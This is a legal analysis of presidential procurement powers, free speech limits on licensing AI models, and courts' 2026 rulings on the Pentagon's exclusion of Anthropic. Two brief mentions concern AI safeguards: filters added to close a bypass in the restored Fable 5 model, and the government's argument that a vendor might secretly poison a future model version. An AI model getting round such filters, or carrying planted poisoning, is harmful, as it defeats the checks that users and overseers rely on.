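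An order with a sufficient link is still invalid if it conflicts with another statute. President Clinton issued an order against contractors that permanently replaced strikers, covering contracts over $100,000. He argued that it would avoid longer disputes and the loss of experienced workers. In *Reich*, the D.C. Circuit struck the order down because federal labor law gave employers the right to hire permanent replacements. When the court refused a rehearing, it noted that the government had conceded that a president cannot use the Procurement Act to override prohibitions in other statutes (text at FindLaw).

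### The vaccine cases

In September 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to require that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. The requirement also covered people who shared a workplace with someone on a federal contract. The administration said vaccination would reduce absences and labor costs, which would probably have satisfied the link test, but three federal appeals courts still ruled against the mandate.

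In the Eleventh Circuit's *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), Judge Britt Grant rejected the link test itself. She wrote that the words "economical and efficient" state the Procurement Act's purpose and give the president no power, and that he can only direct officials to use powers they have under the act's other provisions. Those provisions let an agency set "specific, output-related standards" for what it buys, and she found nothing in them about the general health of a contractor's workforce. Grant also applied the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for extraordinary powers.

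Her reasoning may carry less weight than the result. Another judge on the panel wrote only that the challengers had a "reasonable" chance of winning at trial, as Federal News Network reported, and the third would have upheld the mandate.

The Fifth Circuit's *State of Louisiana v. Biden* (2022) did not decide whether the link test was correct. The court blocked the vaccine mandate under the major questions doctrine, noting that federal contractors employ about a fifth of American workers. It reasoned that earlier presidents had told employers how to behave, whereas Biden was making medical decisions for their employees. It added that the government's theory would also allow a president to order contractors' staff to get below a certain body mass index. The government argued that companies can turn down federal work, but the court was not persuaded because the government is "no ordinary market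 participant".

In January 2023, the Sixth Circuit also affirmed a preliminary injunction, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden*, against an order that required federal contractors' employees to be vaccinated and wear masks. The court held that the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act does not authorize rules that only make contractors more efficient, according to Morrison Foerster's *Sixth Circuit Follows Suit in Affirming Preliminary Injunction* (2023). Such a rule can help a company work faster without improving how the government buys from it.

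The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, upheld the mandate in April 2023 under the link test. Biden then rescinded the order, and in *Kristin Mayes v. Joseph Biden* (2023) the court vacated its opinion because the case was moot, so the ruling no longer binds anyone.

### The minimum wage cases

Biden had also ordered contractors to pay at least $15 an hour, arguing that higher pay would improve morale and reduce turnover. In *Bradford v. Department of Labor* (2024), the Tenth Circuit upheld the rule as it applied to recreation companies that work on federal land under permits, finding that it advanced economy and efficiency. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in January 2025, as Wiessner reported for Reuters.

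A divided Ninth Circuit panel reached the opposite result in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024). Like Grant, the majority read the act's purpose clause as granting no power. It added that Congress had already passed three statutes on contractors' wages, all tied to local rates, and that a national minimum would largely nullify them. The majority wrote that the wage order would fail even the link test, because the Labor Department expected it to cost contractors $1.7 billion a year and to raise government spending. It did not think the order raised a major question, since Presidents Obama and Trump had both used the act to set contractors' wages.

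The panel also found that Biden had exceeded his authority by extending the wage order to subcontractors. That reasoning could limit flow-down clauses for AI. The ruling may not last as a precedent, because the Labor Department asked the full court to rehear the case and Trump rescinded the order in March 2025.

His decision also undid a ruling in Biden's favor. A Fifth Circuit panel had upheld the order in February, reasoning that Biden considered the wage necessary and that it was linked closely enough to efficient procurement, according to Schwabe's *Fifth Circuit Reverses Injunction on Federal Contractor Minimum Wage*. The court vacated that opinion in *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025) because there was no longer an order to dispute.

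The D.C., Fourth and Tenth Circuits accept some version of the link test, while the Sixth Circuit and the Ninth and Eleventh Circuit opinions require the president to be carrying out a specific provision. The Supreme Court has not chosen between these approaches. In a footnote in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), it observed that the Procurement Act does not specifically mention employment discrimination, which Grant read as support for the narrow view. The Fifth Circuit thought the rest of *Chrysler* did not support that reading.

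### Certifications about diversity programs

Trump has used purchasing conditions against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programs. A January 2025 order required contractors to certify that they ran no DEI programs that violated antidiscrimination law, and to agree that this certification was material under the False Claims Act. A federal judge in Maryland blocked the requirement in February 2025. The Fourth Circuit let it take effect the following month and threw out the injunction in February 2026.

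On March 26, 2026, Trump issued another order, barring contractors from "racially discriminatory" DEI activities. Nineteen states and Washington, D.C., which are sometimes contractors themselves, sued in June (Law360, *States Say Trump's DEI Rule For Contractors Is Unclear, Illegal*). They argue that the order leaves contractors to guess which activities the government may penalize (Miller, 2026, *Lawsuit targets Trump administration's anti-DEI federal contract policies*). The administration has asked the Maryland court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the order falls within well-settled law (Law360, *Feds Seek To Throw Out States' Challenge To DEI Contract EO*).

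On October 14, a Maryland federal judge refused to block the order (Wiessner 2026, *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors*). The judge found that the groups challenging it had not shown a likely free speech violation, according to Law360's *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*. The ruling addressed temporary relief and was based on the free speech claim rather than the link test.

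These rulings give only limited support to new conditions on AI. Presidents have put antidiscrimination terms in contracts since 1941, and a contractor who promises to obey existing discrimination law takes on few new obligations. A president who required federal approval of commercial AI models would have no comparable history or existing duty to cite.

### Four possible terms for AI

The table lists predictions of what would happen if a president required each of four purchase terms across the government under the Procurement Act. No court has ruled on any of these terms.

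| Term | Under the link test | If the president needs a specific provision |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing of the purchased model | Stands | Stands |
| Incident reports about that model | Stands | Stands |
| Pre-release testing of every model the vendor makes | May stand, with good evidence of savings | Probably fails |
| No commercial release before federal approval | Probably fails | Almost certainly fails |

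*Security testing* concerns the product's performance, so agencies can require it even under Grant's narrow reading. The act lets agencies set minimum standards for what they buy, and a low price would not make up for a model that leaks government data. A vendor could still object that a particular test is unnecessary, but that objection would not challenge the agency's power to test.

Requiring *incident reports* is almost as easy to justify. If a hospital discovers that attackers can take control of a model the agency also uses, the agency has an obvious reason to want to know. The term would be vulnerable to legal challenge if it required reports on every incident at the company, including those involving unrelated products.

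The choice of circuit would matter most for a term that requires testing every model before release. In the D.C. Circuit, the government could argue that early testing reveals flaws shared by several models and saves agencies the cost of responding to attacks. The court accepted a weaker link to savings in *Chao*. Under the reasoning of the Sixth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, the government would have to identify a statutory provision that covers products it is not buying. The provision that allows terms necessary to an agency's needs does not obviously cover products the agency will not use. The term might survive if officials limited it to models that share weights or security systems with the purchased one.

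A court might also apply the major questions doctrine. The Ninth Circuit declined to apply it to wages because earlier presidents had set them, but that reason would not help the government here. The Fifth Circuit objected to the vaccine mandate partly because it controlled individuals' bodies. Testing a company's software does not do that, so the government could argue for a less demanding standard.

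*A ban on commercial release before approval* is the hardest to defend. Officials could argue that agencies need time to repair their systems before criminals get a powerful hacking model. That resembles the argument in *Kahn*, where part of the saving came from an effect on the whole economy. But *Kahn* also requires the president to respect the structure and purposes of a statute about government purchasing, and a vendor that had to postpone private sales might charge the government more. Because the ban would give officials power over the entire commercial market, judges would also expect Congress to have clearly granted that power. A short delay for one model would have a better chance in the D.C. Circuit than an open-ended approval requirement.

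A vendor headquartered in California can usually sue federal officials there or in Washington, so it could choose the Ninth Circuit if *Nebraska* remains binding. Even if a court struck down a presidential order that set terms for defense contracts under the Procurement Act, the Pentagon could still try to justify the same terms under its own purchasing laws. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) notes that the statute behind much defense purchasing has no "economical and efficient" wording, and that presidents cite only the Procurement Act even for orders that cover defense contracts.

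### Competition and public comment

Most purchases must follow "full and open competition", which means that any responsible company may bid. An agency can ask for what it needs even if few companies can supply it, but it must be able to explain the need. If a solicitation demanded a security certificate that only one developer held, competitors could challenge it on the grounds that other evidence could prove the same level of security. The agency must also choose the winner using only the factors it announced. For example, if it said it would choose the most accurate chatbot, it could not reject the most accurate one because the bidder declined an unannounced test.

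Under 41 U.S.C. § 1707, agencies usually have to invite public comment before they adopt a purchasing policy that significantly affects people outside the agency or imposes significant costs on contractors. The policy cannot take effect until 60 days after publication unless "urgent and compelling circumstances" make that impracticable. A clause that an official writes for a single purchase would not normally be covered.

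Agencies began adding the vaccine mandate clause to contracts within weeks through deviations from the FAR, and the trial judge in *Louisiana* found no urgent circumstances that excused them from the normal process. The GSA also used a deviation for its AI clause, but it had sought comments on two drafts, so a similar challenge would be harder to win.

An agency also cannot avoid review by saying it only followed the president's instructions. The president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the departments that carry out his orders are. In *Nebraska*, the Ninth Circuit faulted the Labor Department for failing to consider alternatives to the $15 wage, even though Biden had chosen the figure. An agency that copied a release ban from an executive order into its contracts could face the same criticism.

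### Bid protests and debarment

A company that wants a government contract can challenge its terms by filing a bid protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, or with the Court of Federal Claims. It should object before the deadline for bids, because both bodies will usually refuse to hear a later objection to a term that was plain from the start.

A timely protest at the GAO normally stops the agency from awarding the contract, though the agency can go ahead if it documents an urgent need. The GAO decides within 100 days and can recommend that the agency rewrite a term or reopen the competition. Agencies don't have to comply, but they nearly always do. The Court of Federal Claims can issue a binding order. Both routes work better for some kinds of purchase than for others. For example, the Pentagon buys many prototypes through agreements called "other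 transactions", which are exempt from the FAR, and the GAO generally reviews only whether the agency was allowed to use one.

Bid protests are also a poor way to make a competitor keep its promises. In one case the Fifth Circuit cited, a losing bidder argued that the winner's offer violated Obama's order on paid sick leave. The Court of Federal Claims replied that compliance was for the agency to manage under the contract. An AI company would probably get the same answer if it complained that a rival's chatbot might violate a neutrality clause after the award.

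Debarment excludes a company from new contracts throughout the executive branch, usually for no more than three years. Under the FAR, an agency may debar a company for fraud, serious breaches or other misconduct that casts doubt on its reliability, but only to protect the government, not to punish the company. The company gets notice of the reasons and 30 days to respond. If important facts are in dispute, the agency normally has to hear evidence on them. The agency can suspend the company immediately while it investigates.

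Refusing a contract term is weak evidence of dishonesty or unreliability, so it would rarely justify debarment. An agency can instead give the work to another company. But if officials keep rejecting a company for every contract without using the formal debarment procedure, the company can ask a court to treat their conduct as an unlawful "de facto debarment". Exclusions on security grounds follow separate statutes with their own procedures.

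### What a company that does not bid can challenge

A developer may lose business because of a federal purchasing rule without ever bidding for a contract, but only actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest can file a protest. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, confirmed this in *Percipient.ai v. United States* (2025). Percipient wanted an intelligence agency to use its image analysis software. The agency had hired another company to build its system, and Percipient argued that the law required both to consider commercial products like its own. The full court held that Percipient could not bring the claim because it had not sought the main contract.

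A developer that is not itself a bidder may be able to sue in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act. It would have to identify a final agency action and show that the action caused its losses. Courts have heard several of the leading cases from parties other than bidders. Labor unions challenged Carter's program, and business associations challenged Clinton's. In *Nebraska*, the states could sue over the wage rule's effect on subcontractors because companies with higher wage bills would pay the states less tax.

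A developer would have a more direct injury than that if customers cancelled because the government had told contractors to avoid its models. The developer would need evidence that customers left because of this instruction, such as cancellation letters that mentioned it. Without a written rule, it would be much harder to show that officials had taken final action or that their action had caused the cancellations.

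An AI developer that wins its suit may still not get its customers back. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit limited its injunction to the states and sheriffs' offices that had sued, leaving other contractors in those states unprotected, according to Justia's summary. The Eleventh Circuit likewise narrowed a nationwide injunction. If a developer won similar relief, cloud companies and defense contractors might still have to follow the rule. The developer would do better to ask the judge to set aside the agency's rule itself, as the states have asked the Maryland court to do with agencies' instructions on DEI.

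## Free speech limits on each power

A company that challenges a federal order can also invoke the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". Congress could fill a gap in the Procurement Act by passing a broader statute, but no statute can override the Constitution. Judges are most suspicious when officials demand to approve speech in advance, and give officials much more freedom to decide which speech the government will pay for.

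### Permission to publish

A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens. Under a licensing rule, for example, an official can suppress speech by not answering an application. If the government instead punishes speech afterwards, the public has at least heard it, and prosecutors have to prove their case.

The U.S. Supreme Court set the main rules for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one in Baltimore without submitting it, and a court convicted him even though the state agreed that the board would have approved the film. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, citing a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints. It held that a censorship scheme needs three safeguards:

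- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the license or go to court, and any restraint in the meantime may only preserve the status quo.
- The courts must reach a final decision promptly.

In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Chicago film ordinance that let officials take 50 to 57 days before going to court.

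Most safety licenses put the burden on the applicant. A drug company, for example, has to convince regulators that its drug is safe before selling it. If *Freedman* applied to AI models, an agency would have perhaps a few weeks to test each one before it had to approve the release or ask a judge to block it. It is also unclear what the agency would have to prove. Maryland's censors could ban a film for obscenity, which the Constitution does not protect, but no settled exception to free speech protection covers a model that is good at finding software flaws.

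Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing. They distinguish an agency approval process from a ban on publishing particular material, which courts allow only when the material poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to allow an approval process for AI models, even if the First Amendment protects the models' development or outputs, because the procedures would protect developers. That is plausible if the license doesn't depend on the content of a model's outputs. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require the *Freedman* safeguards for permits to hold large events in parks, because officials did not consider what anyone planned to say. It still expected clear standards and access to a court. An AI license that tested whether thieves could steal the weights might get the same treatment, but one that tested whether a model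 would explain how to grow a pathogen would be harder to separate from the content of the model's answers.

Lutnick's June letter had none of the *Freedman* safeguards. It imposed an open-ended restriction without requiring the government to prove anything to a judge. But those defects would matter only if a court treated access to Fable 5 as speech.

### Encryption code and the hydrogen bomb

The closest precedents on software concern encryption, which the government once controlled as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle while a student at Berkeley, and officials told him he needed a license to publish it online. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel held in August 1997 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. She barred officials from enforcing them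 against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program, but paused her order during the appeal.

A Ninth Circuit panel agreed with her in May 1999. By then the rules were part of the Export Administration Regulations, which Lutnick later used against Anthropic. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules operated as "a prepublication licensing scheme that burdens scientific expression", gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate safeguards. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, she compared source code to the equations that mathematicians use and distinguished it from code that only machines read.

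Developers cannot rely on her opinion as binding law. That September the Ninth Circuit's judges voted to rehear the case, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges weighing the government's reasons for restricting code must consider what the code can do.

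*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much that qualification can matter. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that the program was partly speech, but it upheld an order to take it down because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea in it.

Courts have less experience with information that is dangerous because people can read it and act on it. The main example is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, even though its author had relied on public sources and interviews. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought his case was different because the article contained technical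 information, a statute specifically authorized the injunction, and wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. The government would cite his ruling to defend an order against publishing a dangerous model's weights. But Warren was a trial judge ruling on one article, so his decision gives little support to a law that would require a license for every frontier model.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

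A developer can make different arguments that releasing a model is speech, depending on whether the government restricts the weights, the outputs or paid access.

**Weights.** *Junger* supports the developer's premise that source code is speech, but the developer must also show that weights are similar to source code. Mark and Scher doubt this because nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one, and because weights give instructions to a machine, not a human reader. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights that training produces. A developer could reply that researchers learn a great deal about how a model works internally by studying its published weights. That reply would help a university laboratory more than a company launching a product.

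The final premise is that, if weights are speech, the government may not require a license to publish them. *Corley* is the main obstacle, since officials could say they object to what the weights do when run. The developer could answer that *Corley* concerned a court order against one program after a trial, whereas a licensing requirement would hold back every model before anyone had found it dangerous.

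**Outputs.** A chatbot's answers are words, so they look more like speech than weights do, but it is unclear who is speaking. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the developer expresses itself when it selects training data, sets the model's objectives and designs its safeguards. Barthold relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court said social media companies make protected editorial choices when they decide which posts to show. Salib (2024), by contrast, argues that developers build these systems to say almost anything, including things nobody at the company has thought of or agrees with. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a person still makes an expressive choice when a language model decides which posts to remove.

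The user may have a stronger First Amendment claim. Mark and Scher think that the amendment probably protects text that a person creates with a model, even if the text is not quite what the person intended. Their view is convincing when someone asks for help with a campaign speech, but less so when someone asks a question, because the answer is no more the user's own speech than a librarian's answer would be.

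A developer can avoid the problem by relying on listeners' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without having to ask the post office for it. Sunstein (2024) likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional problems if they affect human speakers or listeners, even though AI is not human. The objection is that people wrote the propaganda in *Lamont*. Mark and Scher add that a sound, such as a tree falling, does not become speech just because somebody hears it.

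Even if a model's answers are speech, the developer has to show that restricting the model's release restricts that speech. Officials could argue that they are restricting a machine and have no interest in most of what it writes, but a rule about equipment can also violate the First Amendment. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of newspaper ink and paper.

**Paid access.** The developer can easily show that speech sold for profit is still protected, as newspapers and films are. It is harder to show that a hosted model mainly delivers speech, because the same subscription may let a customer use the model to run programs, operate other software or look for weaknesses in a network. The government could restrict those actions without restricting conversation.

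The developer would have a stronger case if officials shut off the whole service, because the shutdown would also block millions of harmless answers. A company that hosts its model can filter requests and cut off individual users, so a judge would want to know why those measures were not enough. Officials cannot rely on such measures for published weights, since users can remove the safeguards. Developers therefore have a better free speech case for hosted access than for weights, because customers receive readable text and the government has less drastic options.

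Filters can also raise free speech questions. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, on the blog speechmap, calls the filters on the restored Fable 5 the first "government-negotiated speech boundary" in a frontier model, because the Commerce Department had reviewed their strictness. The description fits where the filters mistakenly blocked harmless coding requests. But a filter against hacking is easier to defend than one against opinions, and Anthropic had its own reasons to close the bypass.

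### What courts decided in 2025 and 2026

No appeals court has decided whether a model's outputs are speech. The best-known trial court ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the messages were speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive them, according to the Free Speech Center.

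The mother's lawyers had cited an Eleventh Circuit decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners did not want to pay for a license to exhibit him in Augusta, Georgia. The judges said Blackie had no right to free speech. The National Constitution Center recounts that the company's lawyers called the precedent misplaced. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, notes that the parties later settled, so their case produced no definitive answer. Lyons thinks many chatbot outputs are protected.

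Also in May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. The law firm Davis+Gilbert thinks the ruling suggests that AI outputs could be expressive speech. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in a student law journal, points out that the judge did not address that question.

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought two cases against state laws. The first concerns a California law that makes developers publish information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block it in March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026), and xAI appealed. In a brief filed on appeal in July, the Knight Institute argued that the public needs this information (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The outcome could affect federal licensing too, because an agency would probably require developers to disclose test results.

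The second case concerns a Minnesota law against software that lets users make realistic nude images of identifiable people. On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank declined to suspend the law. He found only that xAI had not shown immediate and irreparable harm and did not decide the free speech question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On October 2 the Eighth Circuit blocked the law during the appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order helps xAI, but other developers can learn almost nothing from it about why the law might be invalid.

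### Speech that the government pays for

The government does not have to pay for speech just because the Constitution protects it. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld rules that barred family planning projects from using federal grants to counsel patients about abortion. Doctors could still discuss abortion outside the project, and an organization could use other money for abortion counselling if it kept that work separate from the project. The Court reasoned that the government had chosen to fund one activity and not another, without penalizing anybody.

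The unconstitutional conditions doctrine limits this power: the government may not make people give up a constitutional right to get a benefit, even one it could have refused them altogether. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), Congress had offered money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, but only to organizations with a policy opposing prostitution. The Court struck down the requirement because an organization that adopted the policy to get federal money could not remain neutral in the work it funded itself. Congress may define the program it pays for, but it may not "leverage funding to regulate speech outside the contours of the program itself".

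That line depends on how the government describes the program. Chief Justice John Roberts admitted in his opinion that officials can always define a program to include the condition they want. Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought Congress could reasonably choose partners who shared its views.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), which opposes government overreach, applied both cases to AI in a brief supporting Anthropic. It conceded that an agency must consider the ethical limits a supplier places on its product, and that the Pentagon could have ended its own contract with Anthropic. But it objected to excluding the company from contracts unrelated to the dispute. This applies the two cases sensibly, although both concerned grants. Contractors also have some protection against retaliation for their opinions, and Anthropic relied on it in its lawsuits.

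### A neutrality rule as specification, vendor-wide term and license

A government demand that "the model must be ideologically neutral" would be lawful in some settings and almost certainly unlawful in others.

The rule is easy to defend *as a specification for an agency's own system*. Executive Order 14319 already directs agencies to buy neutral models. A chatbot on an agency's website speaks for the government, which may choose its own message. A chatbot for staff is a tool, and the agency may specify its design. The vendor can still sell a more opinionated version to other customers, much as the doctors in *Rust* could speak freely outside the project.

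A vendor's objection that "neutral" is too vague would be weaker when the government is buying models than when it is licensing them. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required officials to consider "general standards of decency" when they awarded arts grants. It reasoned that imprecise rules raise less serious constitutional problems when the government acts "as patron rather than as sovereign".

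The rule would probably be unconstitutional *as a term covering the vendor's public model*, because the agency would be using one contract to control what the vendor's other customers can read. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants. A station that got only 1 percent of its income from the grants could not editorialize even with the other 99 percent. A neutrality term for a public chatbot would similarly apply to everything the chatbot wrote because the government had bought a small share of that output.

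The agency could reply that the vendor uses the same weights for both products, so a bias in one is likely to appear in the other. That would justify testing the purchased version thoroughly but not controlling the public version, because vendors can often change a model's default behavior for one customer through instructions or extra training. A vendor that couldn't do so cheaply might make its public model neutral as well to keep the contract. A court would be less likely to find that outcome unconstitutional, since the agency would have set terms only for its own system.

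If outputs count as speech, imposing the rule *as a condition of release* would be a prior restraint based on viewpoint. The developer could not avoid the rule by giving up federal business, and officials would decide which answers were too partisan for the public to read. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A vague standard would be much more dangerous in a release condition than in a contract, because officials could use it to hold back models whose answers they disliked.

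The government's best precedent is *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), in which the Supreme Court let regulators require licensed broadcasters to present both sides of public issues. The Court relied on the shortage of radio frequencies, which kept most would-be broadcasters off the air. It later refused to extend that reasoning to newspapers and the internet. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but this is because money and chips are scarce, which makes AI developers more like newspapers, which were also expensive to start, than like broadcasters.

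The government could still argue that outputs are not speech. FIRE (2025), a free speech group, warned in a brief in the *Garcia* case that accepting this argument would give officials "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. Officials could then require a political slant as easily as they could forbid one through the neutrality rule. But even if outputs were not speech, under Conway's ruling a developer could assert its users' right to receive them.

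## Excluding a supplier: two courts on Anthropic and the Pentagon

The First Amendment also limits how the government can treat contractors who criticize it. In 2026 two federal courts considered whether the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because of the company's public statements or because the company had refused a contract term. They gave opposite answers, partly because they were reviewing different measures under different statutes.

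### From a contract dispute to an exclusion

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January, Hegseth extended that demand to every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. Judge Lin summarized the Pentagon's position in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*: the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools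 can safely do.

The private talks stayed respectful. Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both sides also argued their cases in public.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later found these threats inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

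Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on March 3 he formally made the designation under two statutes. A few days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

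### The two supply chain statutes

A supply chain risk designation lets an agency exclude a supplier on security grounds without the usual debarment procedure. In 2010, Congress passed the provision that is now 10 U.S.C. § 3252 because it feared that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. In 2018, it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which includes 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

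| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
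| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the class of actions the agency may take |
| Notice | To congressional committees, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | To the supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless the need is urgent |
| Route to court | Federal district court, under the Administrative Procedure Act | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of notice |

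The word "adversary" makes § 3252 much harder to use against an American company that openly disagrees with the Pentagon. The broader wording of § 4713 removes that obstacle, but an agency using it must normally hear the supplier's side before acting. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency can postpone that step until it has dealt with the emergency.

Both statutes concern what the government buys, directly or through its contractors. An agency can use § 4713 to bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts under them, but not to stop the supplier from selling to private customers.

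### Judge Lin on sovereign power

Lawfare reported that both sides agreed the California case was ready for a decision on the written record. In her August 27 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin ruled against the government-wide ban, the bar on commercial ties and the § 3252 designation. She could not review the § 4713 designation, because Congress had reserved such cases for the D.C. Circuit.

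Lin first had to decide how much freedom the government had as Anthropic's customer. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board dismissed a teacher for criticizing its spending in a letter to a newspaper. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher but told judges to weigh a public employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this test to contractors. A trash hauler in Kansas claimed that his county had ended his contract because he criticized its commissioners. The Court held that the First Amendment protected him, but that judges should give some deference to the county's interests as a customer.

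Lin held that the *Pickering* balance did not apply to the measures against Anthropic because they were "an exercise of sovereign power, not contractual power". It would have applied if the Pentagon had only ended its contract with the company. But officials had permanently barred Anthropic from all federal work and told private companies to stop dealing with it. They had also denounced it publicly, which Lin saw as an attempt to deter other AI companies and contractors. The government's lawyer conceded at the hearing that *Pickering* covers only actions to keep or end a contractual relationship.

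Lin's description best fits the order to private companies. The government-wide ban is harder to classify, because an agency that stops using Claude is still acting as a customer. Lin could treat the ban as a sovereign act because she considered the measures together, as the government had agreed she should. A future administration that ended its contracts one by one, without trying to control anyone else's purchases, would have a much stronger claim to the deference that *Umbehr* allows. But Lin found that Anthropic would also win under *Pickering*, so the result did not depend on how she classified the ban.

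**Retaliation.** Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken them anyway. Hegseth's February 27 post, in which he accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", was direct evidence of his motives. Michael's four-page memo of March 2, the only analysis behind the designation, helped Anthropic even more, because he wrote that the risk had increased when the company insisted on its terms, and again when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

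The government replied that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years, and in that time had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and praised Claude. She found no record of a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. Lin inferred that officials were willing to make a deal quietly once they had punished the company in public.

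She also worried about how far the government's theory might extend. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer was "reticent to offer" an answer.

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to object before it takes away a protected interest. Damage to a reputation is not enough by itself, but it can qualify when it comes with the loss of a legal right. In 1971 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a Wisconsin law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and barred anyone from selling alcohol to those named. Lin held that Anthropic had suffered similar harm because officials had labeled it an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

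Lin thought an earlier hearing could have prevented a basic mistake. Michael mainly worried that Anthropic might disable or change Claude during a military operation, which the company had no technical means of doing. The government later dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and tests it first, so Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing from the company.

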